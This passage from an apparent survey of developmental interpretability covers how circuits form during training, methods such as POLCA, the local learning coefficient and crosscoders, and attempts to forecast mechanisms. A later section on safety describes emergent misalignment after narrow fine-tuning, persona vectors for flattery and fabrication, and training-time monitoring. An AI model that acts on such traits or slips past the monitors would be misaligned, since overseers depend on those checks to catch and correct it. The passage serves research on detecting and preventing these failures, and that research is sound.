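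Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations while leaving the top heads of the other type in place. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy on tasks with ten worked examples about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. In the smallest model the two types mattered about equally, so a researcher who studied only that model would have overestimated how much induction heads matter in larger ones.

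Much of the apparent conflict between this and the evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning comes from differences in what researchers measure. Olsson and colleagues compared the loss late in a text with the loss near its start. On that measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, although the gap shrank as models got larger. Researchers have used "in-context learning" for two different abilities: predicting a long document better as it goes on, and working out a task from ten examples.

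Some function-vector heads began as induction heads. Their induction scores were high early in training and fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change in the other direction. They speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. The order alone doesn't establish this, since induction may just be quicker to learn. A better test would be to suppress induction heads early in training and see whether function-vector heads still form.

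### Two ways to add

Two networks can also solve the same task perfectly with different algorithms. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks on addition modulo 59. One was a standard one-layer transformer, and the other was the same except that its attention weights were constant. Both represented numbers as points on circles. The standard transformer added the angles, which is the rotation algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found and which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The other network took the average of the two points:

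$$\tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos(wa)+\cos(wb)\\ \sin(wa)+\sin(wb)\end{pmatrix} = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\begin{pmatrix}\cos(w(a+b)/2)\\ \sin(w(a+b)/2)\end{pmatrix}$$

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle. The network only has to identify the line, or rather the pair of thin slices around it, so Zhong and colleagues named this algorithm the Pizza. The logits for a possible answer $c$ are

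$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\big|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two inputs are. In arithmetic modulo 7, both 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 equal 1. With frequencies 1 and 2, the Clock gives the correct answer a total logit of 2.00 in both cases, while the Pizza gives it 2.00 for 4 + 4 but only about 0.85 for 3 + 5. When two points are almost opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre and carries little information about the answer. The network uses several circles, which compensates for this. The constant-attention network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with only its main circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

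The Pizza formula explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in that network's logits for each main circle, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. Architecture probably matters because the Clock has to multiply two inputs, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only an absolute value, which ordinary neurons compute easily. As Zhong and colleagues varied the network's width and attention strength, they saw sharp switches between the two algorithms. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others used no circles.

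Analyzing the finished networks revealed these differences, which accuracy could not have shown. So researchers can study how widely an algorithm recurs by comparing finished networks, without any training history.

### Other seeds and architectures

Language models vary between runs too, even when their average scores are similar. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured this by training Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, nine more times each, with different initial weights and a different data order in every new run. Of the 50 runs, including the originals, only two had unusual final accuracy. Both were 410-million-weight models whose loss had spiked during training.

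The runs agreed less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5. If each of four options were equally popular, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two runs chose the same answer 62.5 per cent of the time. These results describe behaviour, and the study's other measures concern representations and phases of training, so the study does not establish whether the runs formed the same circuits.

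Other work suggests that the location of a mechanism depends partly on chance. According to Biderman and colleagues, Rivière and Trott found in 2025 that the heads most responsible for handling ambiguous words were in different layers in different runs. Those runs could still share an algorithm. But Biderman and colleagues also describe a 2025 study in which Li and colleagues trained hundreds of small models and found that particular attention patterns correlated with particular ways of generalising to unfamiliar data. Models that look alike on familiar data may therefore contain mechanisms that give different answers on unfamiliar data. With so many models, the correlation is unlikely to be an accident of one run, but researchers would have to change the attention patterns to show that they cause the behaviour.

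Induction heads formed within roughly the first 2 per cent of training in all three models in Xu's study, although the models differed in both architecture and training. None of the models had an attention sink in its first two layers at any checkpoint. The share of heads acting as sinks rose gradually in two of the models, but in OLMo-1B it jumped from 7 to 70 per cent between neighbouring checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens. With only one run of each model, it isn't possible to tell whether the architecture, the data or chance caused this difference.

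### What further training keeps

Companies usually fine-tune a model after its main training, and this may strengthen existing circuits. A 2024 case study by Prakash and colleagues found that fine-tuning enhanced a model's existing mechanism for tracking entities in a text (cited in Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026, *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*).

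Existing circuits can also prevent new ones from forming. In their 2025 experiments, Singh and colleagues trained a network on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve, then switched to data that also allowed learning from context. In-context learning appeared for a while if they switched early, but never appeared if the hybrid strategy had fully formed. The effect of new training data can therefore depend on what the model has already learned.

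Kong and colleagues studied a more drastic change. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model starts with hidden tokens and fills them in over several steps, using context on both sides. Developers can make one by retraining an autoregressive model. The researchers compared two such conversions, from Qwen2.5-7B to Dream and from LLaMA-2-7B to DiffuLLaMA.

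Two of their tasks depend mainly on earlier text: the John and Mary task and completing a year with a larger number. The other two depend on the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and in infilling it supplies a missing passage. For each model and task, the researchers took the 1,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores. These are the approximate number of edges that the two models shared, calculated from the reported Jaccard index, and the average layer of the important components:

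| Task | Original model | Shared edges | Average layer before | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | Qwen | 320 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| John and Mary | LLaMA | 160 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Larger year | Qwen | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Larger year | LLaMA | 100 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA | 60 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen | 370 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
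| Infilling | LLaMA | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

Computation for Countdown and infilling moved to much earlier layers in both conversions. Accuracy rose on these tasks and fell on the other two. Qwen's accuracy on Countdown, for example, rose from 24 to 48 per cent. Kong and colleagues suggest that retraining preserves old circuits where they still suit the task and reorganises them where the model can benefit from context on both sides.

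The depth figures support this better than the shared edges do. The Qwen pair shared more edges on infilling than on the John and Mary task, the opposite of what one would expect if edge overlap simply depended on the type of task. However, there is some causal evidence that the inherited edges matter. Removing the edges that the Qwen pair shared on the John and Mary task cut accuracy to 28 per cent, whereas removing an equal number of unshared edges left it at about 92 per cent.

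The top 1,000 edges are not a complete circuit, and the researchers analysed only examples that both models in a pair got right, about a fifth of the total for Countdown. The conversion also changed the training objective, the data and the way the model generates text all at once. To find out which of these moved the computation, one could train a second copy of the original model on the same additional data but keep it autoregressive.

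## Can a new mechanism be detected before anyone has reverse-engineered it?

Researchers could follow the John and Mary circuit through Pythia's training because others had already reverse-engineered it in GPT-2 small. The progress measures for modular addition depend on knowing that the network uses waves. Neither approach can find a mechanism that nobody has described, and a large model presumably contains many of them.

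Watching the loss for sudden drops can reveal some new mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues saw a bump in the loss when induction heads formed, but most changes are too small to leave one. Suppose a model learns a skill that matters for one token in a thousand, and its loss on those tokens falls from 3.0 to 0.5. The average loss then falls by only 0.0025. If many such skills arrive at different times, the total can look like a smooth curve. Barez and colleagues therefore warn that a smooth loss curve is no evidence against abrupt changes.

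### Jumps that come from the metric

A badly chosen score can also produce a jump where the model improved gradually. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported "emergent abilities", which small models seemed to lack and larger ones suddenly had. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the tokens are independent, steady progress on single tokens looks like this:

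| Accuracy on each token | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers correct | 0.1% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 59.9% |

According to Barez and colleagues, this explains some but not all of the reported cases. Later studies found sharp changes within single training runs in continuous measures, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations. In 2024, for example, Chang and colleagues followed a million held-out tokens through five training runs. The loss on individual tokens sometimes rose or fell suddenly, at consistent points across the runs.

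The original dispute was mostly about model size, but the same changes may be easier to study during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) cites research in which pretraining loss predicted a model's abilities better than its number of weights did.

A continuous score is a good check on a reported jump, but it doesn't show whether the mechanism changed. In the modular addition network, for instance, the test loss stayed flat while the circuit formed.

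### Splitting up the loss

Splitting the loss into parts can reveal changes in single skills that the average hides. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the loss both by example and by direction of movement in weight space. Splitting by direction is useful because predicting one token may take several skills, which the model learns at different times.

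Their method, POLCA, first chooses a set of perpendicular directions. At regular intervals during training, it adds the directions in which the loss curves most steeply, leaving out any part that earlier choices already cover. For an example $x$ and a direction $b$ of length 1, the change in loss between two checkpoints is then roughly

$$\big(b \cdot \nabla L(x; w_t)\big)\,\big(b \cdot (w_{t+1} - w_t)\big)$$

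The first factor is how fast the loss on $x$ changes as the weights move along $b$, and the second is how far they moved. If the slope is −2 and the weights moved by 0.01, the method attributes a 0.02 drop in loss to this direction. The full method also corrects for curvature. Adding up these contributions over training gives each example one curve per direction, and a clustering algorithm groups examples whose curves have similar shapes.

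Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on a transformer with 9 million weights that added three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves mostly recovered the position of each digit in the answer, but not the skill of carrying a 1 from the previous column. Carries made up 51 per cent of the cluster where they were most common, and about half of all columns of random digits produce a carry anyway. With POLCA, the best cluster contained 97 per cent carries. More than a third of the POLCA clusters, but none of the clusters from ordinary loss curves, changed most sharply after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off.

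The comparison somewhat favors POLCA, because it clusters the examples again for every direction, which gives it many more chances to produce one very pure cluster. The researchers also knew about carrying in advance and could check for it. They had no list of skills to check for in a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They kept 26 directions, and 22 of them had at least one cluster that fitted a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The researchers chose the final descriptions partly by hand, and examples that fit the same description may not share a mechanism.

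Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that a single direction may mix several concepts. POLCA also needs very frequent checkpoints (every 20 steps in the arithmetic model), and finding the steepest directions in a large network takes a lot of compute.

Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, instead takes the directions from the recorded weight updates, choosing those along which the weights moved together most. In a small induction task, suppressing the leading directions during training reduced accuracy on new examples, while suppressing comparable control directions did not. This is causal evidence that such directions matter for learning, and the POLCA experiments don't provide evidence of this kind. But Honarvar's method finds the directions only after the training run has finished, and the largest language model it has been applied to is Pythia-70M.

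### Measuring how many ways the weights can vary

A different approach measures the shape of the loss around the current weights, rather than individual skills. Many changes to a network's weights don't affect its output, and how many depends on how the network computes its answers. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which different weights can give the same function. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to single points in a neural network's weight space.

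Take a point $w^*$ where the loss is at a local minimum, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of that minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume shrinks too, and in the simplest case

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. (In general the formula has an extra logarithmic factor.) Two networks with a single weight $w$ and a minimum at zero show how it works:

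- **If the loss is $w^2$**, it stays within $\epsilon$ when $w$ is between $-\epsilon^{1/2}$ and $\epsilon^{1/2}$. The "volume" is the length of this interval, $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$.
- **If the loss is $w^4$**, the interval runs from $-\epsilon^{1/4}$ to $\epsilon^{1/4}$ and its length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$.

When $\epsilon$ falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the first interval shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only from about 0.63 to 0.2. The weight can vary more around the second minimum, so the LLC there is lower. Measures based on ordinary curvature don't distinguish $w^4$ from a completely flat loss, because the second derivative at zero is 0 for both. A weight that has no effect adds nothing to $\lambda$, while each weight with an ordinary quadratic effect adds 1/2. One can therefore think of the LLC as half the effective number of weights that matter,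 which need not be a whole number.

The theory also suggests why the LLC might change when a mechanism forms. A Bayesian learner that has seen $n$ examples favours the region of weights with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

$$F_n \approx n L_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on those examples. A simple solution with a somewhat higher loss can win while data is scarce and lose later. If a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower and an LLC 10 higher, the learner switches to it at about 9,100 examples, and the LLC jumps. *Patterning* (2026) stresses a related consequence: when several algorithms achieve the same loss, the LLC determines which one such a learner prefers.

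Gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner, so this is only an analogy for ordinary training. Small autoencoders show similar sudden switches under both kinds of learning, but nobody has shown that the connection holds in general.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute the volume directly for a realistic network. Lau and colleagues instead sample weights near $w^*$ and measure how much worse they perform:

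$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[L_n(w)\big] - L_n(w^*)\Big), \qquad p(w) \propto \exp\!\Big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over weights drawn with probability $p(w)$, which is higher for weights that have low loss and are close to $w^*$. The constant $\gamma$ sets how strongly the samples are pulled towards $w^*$, and $\beta$ is normally $1/\log n$. If this pull is negligible, the average excess loss is $1/(2n\beta)$ when the loss is $w^2$ and $1/(4n\beta)$ when it is $w^4$. The formula then gives the correct values, 1/2 and 1/4.

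To draw the samples, the researchers start at the checkpoint and take many small steps. Each step follows the gradient on a batch of data, with a pull back towards the checkpoint and random noise added. A step takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary training, and every checkpoint needs a fresh set of samples.

In deep linear networks, where the true values are known, the estimates were accurate with up to 100 million weights. For transformers, there are no known true values to compare with. The theory also assumes that $w^*$ is a local minimum, which is unlikely in the middle of training, when researchers most want to use the estimate. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) adds that the sampler is not guaranteed to converge and can take considerable resources to calibrate. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory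 to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) had to tune its settings to keep the results numerically stable. So changes in an estimated LLC, and the order of two estimates made in the same way, are more reliable than the values themselves.

### Stages in small transformers

Researchers at Timaeus and their collaborators have made the LLC the main tool of what they call developmental interpretability. Kendiukhov uses the term more broadly, for any study of how mechanisms form, change and stabilise during training.

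The central experiment is by Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights and no MLPs, and estimated its LLC throughout training. They then divided training wherever the LLC curve briefly levelled off. Only after that did they look for changes in the model's behaviour and attention heads:

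| Training steps | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learns common phrases of three or four tokens and starts to use word position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads develop, and the LLC falls |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

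The boundaries were similar in runs from other random starts. The LLC thus marked the period when induction heads formed, and computing it required no prior description of an induction head. But the researchers already had such a description and used it to decide what to measure in that period. They could not fully explain why the LLC fell in the third stage.

A second model, with about 50,000 weights, is a better example of a change that could not be seen in the loss. It was trained to infer a linear function from examples in its context. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse at learning from context when the inputs were unusually large. The LLC fell markedly over the same period. Many weights in the layers that rescale the model's activations also went to zero, so a large part of the network stopped affecting the output. If this explains the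 fall, which it may, the LLC detected a simplification of the network rather than the formation of a new circuit.

Despite the paper's title, neither experiment shows that degeneracy *drives* development. Hoogland and colleagues write that the stages coincide with the changes and leave the causal question to future work. Researchers with several measurements to choose from can also fairly easily find one that changes between any two points in training. The induction result is more convincing than the others because the circuit was known independently.

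### From the whole network to single heads

An LLC for the whole network can show that something changed but not where. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues addressed this in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) by varying only one head's weights. They could also measure the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as program code.

The heads' curves started out similar and then diverged. When the researchers clustered the curves by shape, the clusters matched the types they had identified from the heads' behaviour: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and "multigram" heads, which predict common sequences of tokens that may have gaps between them. The multigram type is looser than the others because it includes every head that did not fit one of them. The researchers could not have clustered the heads confidently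 using only the values at the end of training. In the second layer, heads with a high LLC tended to have memorised more sequences, and heads with a low LLC tended to follow a simple rule.

The two induction heads had nearly the same LLC at the end of training, but one had a much higher LLC when measured on code. This suggested that it specialised in patterns common in code. Ablation supported this, since removing that head hurt predictions most on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

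The method also led to a previously undescribed circuit. The researchers suspected that the two layers start to work together on complex sequences partway through training. To look for this, they measured each head's LLC on text generated by a one-layer model, which contains only the simpler patterns. Around the third stage, the first-layer multigram heads' values began to fall. This was surprising because ablation indicated that these heads predicted multigrams throughout training. The researchers guessed that the heads were switching from simple sequences to supplying information to second-layer heads.

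They tested the guess on one second-layer head that helps to close brackets, using path patching to replace what the first-layer multigram heads sent to it. From about the predicted point in training onwards, this raised the loss on text with nested brackets. By the end of training, it had little effect on text with unnested brackets. The LLC led to the guess, but the evidence that the heads form a circuit came from ablation, path patching and the weights.

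Barez and colleagues note that these refined estimates take a lot of compute and that researchers have so far demonstrated them only on toy models. Each head needs its own round of sampling at each checkpoint, so a model with thousands of heads would need thousands of rounds per checkpoint.

### Susceptibilities

More recent work uses the same sampling to connect parts of the model with kinds of text. For a component $C$ and a token $y$ that follows the context $x$, the susceptibility is

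$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\text{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big]$$

Here $\phi_C$ is a quantity that depends on the component, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token, and $L$ is the average loss. The covariance, taken over weights sampled near the checkpoint, estimates how the component would respond if that token in that context became slightly more common in the training data. Each token has one value per head, and tokens that the model predicts in similar ways should have similar lists of values.

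*Structural Inference* (2025) introduced the method on a transformer with 3 million weights and used it to identify the heads of the induction circuit. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped susceptibilities throughout training. It shows the induction circuit developing and reports a structure that researchers had not noticed before.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied it to 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M and found 510 clusters that people could interpret. One contained endings such as "'m" and "'ve" after "I", and another contained the opening brackets of multiple-choice answers. Half of the clusters matched a feature that sparse autoencoders had found in Pythia-70M. The same tokens also grouped together in models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

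This is by far the largest-scale test of the approach, but the clusters are groups of tokens, not circuits. Two models could produce the same clusters while using different mechanisms to predict the tokens. Agreement with sparse autoencoders is also weaker support than it seems, since autoencoders find describable features even in random networks.

### Objections to the theory

Joar Skalse (2023) objects in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise. The LLC measures how complex a function is for one particular way of arranging the weights, so one can design a model that gives an intuitively implausible function the lower LLC, as Skalse does with polynomials. In the discussion that followed, a defender of the theory accepted much of this, saying that the theory goes a long way towards explaining how a model with too many weights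 *can* generalise, but not why neural networks do so on natural data. Both thought the theory would be useful for understanding phase transitions, so the objection mostly doesn't apply to using the LLC as a detector.

Another criticism, which affects that role more directly, is that the theory's formulas hold exactly only in the limit of infinite data and for perfect degeneracies. The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that the errors could be enormous for a network with many weights and finite data. An estimate could still usefully measure how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the weights, but researchers would have to justify it by experiment rather than by the theorems.

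### Following features between checkpoints

These methods produce curves and clusters that researchers still have to interpret. Features are easier to interpret, so it would be useful to see when each one appears. But it is hard to match features at one checkpoint to those at the next.

If a researcher trains a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint, the features come out in a different order each time, and their directions may have changed. Suppose a feature points along $(1, 0)$ at an early checkpoint and along $(0.6, 0.8)$ at a later one, where a new, unrelated feature points along $(0.8, -0.6)$. The new feature is closer to the old direction than the original feature now is, so matching features by direction would pair the wrong ones.

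A crosscoder avoids this by learning one set of features for all the checkpoints together. If $a_t(x)$ is the model's activation on text $x$ at checkpoint $t$, it computes

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_t E_t\, a_t(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat a_t(x) = D_t f(x) + c_t$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each checkpoint has its own matrices $E_t$ and $D_t$, but all checkpoints share the feature values $f(x)$, and training keeps most of these values at zero. Each feature has one column in every $D_t$. If the column is close to zero at early checkpoints and long at later ones, the feature formed in between. If the column changes direction, the feature has drifted.

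The shared values solve the matching problem by assuming that a feature responds to the same texts whenever it is present. That assumption is doubtful for a neuron like Cammarata's, which first detected "iy" and later "do it yourself". A crosscoder might represent the neuron's history as one feature fading and another appearing. Because it is trained to use few features, a crosscoder may also omit a feature that is present but weak, and so date that feature's appearance too late.

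Barez and colleagues report that studies of this kind, including work by Inaba and colleagues in 2025 and Ge and colleagues in 2026, find that features form in a fairly consistent order. Features for single tokens and surface statistics form first. More abstract ones, including features that respond to the same meaning in several languages, form later. Individual features start out noisy and become coherent, and their directions continue to drift for some time before they settle. Someone comparing two checkpoints can therefore mistake an old feature that has moved for a new one.

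This order is plausible and resembles the progression from token pairs to phrases to induction in Hoogland and colleagues' model. But it is an order of features, not of circuits. Researchers have to trace what feeds into a feature to learn how the model computes it, and intervene on the feature to learn whether the model uses it.

### What a detector leaves to circuit analysis

None of these methods currently replaces circuit analysis. POLCA identifies examples that improve together, the LLC identifies periods and heads, and a crosscoder identifies features, but none recovers the steps of an algorithm. Hoogland and colleagues say of their own method that someone still has to interpret a change after detecting it. For the bracket circuit, the researchers interpreted the change with the same tools that others use on finished models.

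The methods can narrow the search considerably. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues did not have to patch every pair of heads at every checkpoint, because they could use the curves to choose which heads to examine and when. This could save a great deal of work in a large model if running the detector takes less work than the search it replaces. Nobody has shown that it does for the refined LLC.

Researchers also don't know how much the detectors miss. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to show up as separate stages in the LLC of a whole network, so a new circuit may form without producing one. Most of the evidence so far comes from finding mechanisms that researchers already knew about or explaining a detected change afterwards. A stricter test would be to train networks on data that makes several known mechanisms form at different times, give the checkpoints to researchers who don't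 know which mechanisms to expect, and count the mechanisms they find and the false alarms they raise.

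## Can studying circuits as they form predict or change what a model becomes?

If a detector finds a mechanism only after training has finished, it is too late to redirect the run. Biderman and colleagues want research on training to achieve three goals, each harder than the last. The first is to predict a property of a model before its training ends, and ideally before it begins. The second is to notice during training that a model is developing undesirably and intervene to change the outcome. The third is to design a model by choosing its properties in advance and building a training procedure that reliably produces them.

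They regard these abilities as signs of understanding but not proof, since a curve fitted to past runs can predict the next one without explaining anything. Conversely, Nanda and colleagues could explain how their network came to generalise but not predict when it would.

### Why forecasting is harder than explaining

Developers can already predict a model's final average loss from its size and the available compute, using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to smaller runs. They use these predictions to plan training and to notice when a run goes wrong. Scaling laws are much less useful for predicting a single skill, which may appear abruptly and barely affect the average loss.

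Someone explaining a past transition already knows when it happened, so they can try many internal measurements and report whichever one changed first. A forecaster has to choose the measurement beforehand and also count the false alarms. Suppose a signal rises before 9 out of 10 known transitions, but also rises 90 times when no transition follows. Only one alarm in 11 is then correct, which can't be found by looking only at the 10 transitions.

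In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective. The precursors of grammar in BERT and of fact recall show there can be time for a warning, but researchers identified them only afterwards.

### Attempts at real forecasts

The best forecast of a circuit concerns induction heads. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models with different batch sizes (the number of sequences in each update) and context sizes (the number of tokens in each sequence). They dated each model's induction heads from the point at which attention to the right token began to climb. With batch size $B$ and context size $C$, the number of updates this takes is roughly

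$$U \approx \frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Doubling the batch size therefore means that the heads begin to form after about 23 per cent fewer updates but about 55 per cent more tokens. For Pythia, which used batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about step 390. Model size made no significant difference in the range from 50 million to 6.9 billion weights.

The correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts overstates the formula's accuracy, because it comes from the same 35 models that the researchers used to fit the formula. Both counts also include the batch size multiplied by the context size, so they would rise together even if the predicted number of updates were poor. In a better test, the researchers repeatedly fitted the formula to 28 models and predicted the other seven. The formula usually explained 80 to 90 per cent of the variance.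 This is a good result, but all 35 models had already been trained, so it is not a forecast recorded before a run began.

The formula may also depend on the kind of data. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, longer contexts delayed a similar mechanism. Aoyama and colleagues think this is because a longer context in that artificial task mostly adds distractions, while in ordinary text it also supplies more repeated phrases and more tokens per update. In their semi-artificial text, heads never formed if a repeated token had only a 10 per cent chance of being followed by the same token as before, however often tokens recurred. Early formation is also not always good. With a context of 1,024 tokens and a fixed amount of training text, the final loss was lowest at a batch size of 64, although larger batches produced the heads after fewer updates.

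Other methods forecast behaviour. In 2023, Stella Biderman and others tried to predict which sequences a large model would memorise, using smaller models and early checkpoints of the same run. The early checkpoints worked better, but the researchers judged the method insufficient, and the problem is still open. Barez and colleagues also describe a 2024 method in which Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task so that the skill appeared in weaker models than usual. They measured how this shift depended on the amount of fine-tuning data, and used that to predict whether the skill would emerge without fine-tuning in models trained with up to four times as much compute. None of these methods requires knowing a circuit. Even Aoyama and colleagues use circuit research only to define the event they predict.

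### The safety case for watching training

A behavioural test can't reveal a dangerous ability that a model doesn't yet show. If the mechanism behind the ability forms before the behaviour appears, monitoring the model's internals could give developers time to respond. An unwanted mechanism might also be easier to recognise while it is forming, because researchers can compare neighbouring checkpoints and examine only what has changed. It may also have fewer redundant copies at that stage, which would make ablation results easier to interpret. In Singh and colleagues' network, one induction head had nearly solved the task before the others developed.

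But a partly formed mechanism can also mislead. An alarm based on the early peak in class-selective neurons would have flagged something temporary. Researchers also recognised most known precursors by working backwards from a finished mechanism, and they may have no finished example of the mechanisms that safety researchers most want to catch, such as one for deception.

Emergent misalignment is a useful test of the idea. It occurs when developers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of bad examples and the model starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Barez and colleagues report that features associated with a model's persona can predict whether fine-tuning will cause this. Work from 2025 had also reported a sudden internal change that signalled the problem, but *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) could not reproduce it reliably. The fine-tuned weights and their gradients occasionally shifted,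 but not consistently at the same time as the behaviour. The model's representations drifted back and forth whether its behaviour was improving or getting worse.

The behaviour was also fragile. At first, a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers evened out superficial differences between the good and bad texts, the models repeatedly became misaligned and recovered. So a monitor may be able to predict the outcome of fine-tuning, but one that relies on detecting a phase transition could easily miss the misalignment.

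### Intervening in a run

The closest approach to steering a run in progress uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers can find one automatically from a description of the trait. They subtract the model's average activations when it doesn't show the trait from those when it does:

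$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{no trait}}$$

During fine-tuning, movement along $v$ correlates strongly with changes in the trait, so developers can use it to monitor the trait. Before fine-tuning, they can also measure how far each training example points along $v$ and remove those likely to cause unwanted changes.

Developers can also limit an unwanted trait by adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations during training, even though this pushes the model towards the trait. Suppose fitting the data would normally shift the activations by three units along $v$. If the developers add those three units themselves, the weights no longer have to produce much of that shift to fit the data. When the developers later stop adding the vector, the model has less of the trait than it would have acquired otherwise.

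The method works on activations, so developers can use it without knowing which components write or read the direction. This makes it practical, but also means that they can't be sure what else they are changing. Barez and colleagues warn that such directions may fail in new situations and that adding one may affect several features at once.

They also describe a complete system, which would monitor a chosen quantity at each checkpoint, compare it with a range set in advance, change the training if the quantity left that range, and then check that the problem had gone and did not return. Researchers have demonstrated individual steps, but no published system carries out the whole loop at scale. The final check matters because corrections can have side effects. In a 2025 experiment by Borkar and colleagues, adding one person's information to the training data made a model memorise about 7.5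 times as much of other people's information. Deleting personal information could also make the model memorise more of what remained.

### Designing what a model learns

Barez and colleagues count several other methods as interventions. Developers set these up before training starts, so the methods are closer to design, although each is meant to secure only one property.

The simplest way to change what a model becomes is to leave out unwanted data. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), researchers tried to keep language models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They listed suspicious terms and removed every document that contained at least two, about 8 per cent of the main training data. In one version, a small classifier rechecked flagged documents during the last stage of training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550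 billion tokens.

The filtered models did poorly on questions about the targeted biology, but filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the removed kind of text, which is more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added afterwards could resist. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, because filtering keeps facts out of the weights without stopping a model from learning to use its context.

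Filtering also depends on finding the right documents. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced, is more forgiving. Developers keep the data but reserve part of the network for what the model learns from it, and delete that part later. The version in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) is easy to write down. For a text $z$, each weight $w_i$ changes by

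$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\, m_i(z)\,\frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial w_i}$$

If $z$ is about the unwanted topic, $m_i$ is 1 for the reserved weights and 0 for all others. On text known to be harmless, the reserved weights are switched off so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. All weights are trained on text whose status is uncertain.

Cloud and colleagues found that even when text on the topic is unlabelled, much of the knowledge the developers want to remove goes to the reserved part of the network, an effect they call absorption. They attribute this to the competition between circuits described earlier. Once the reserved part predicts such text well, little error remains for other weights to correct. In one experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream, and words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with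 that dimension too.

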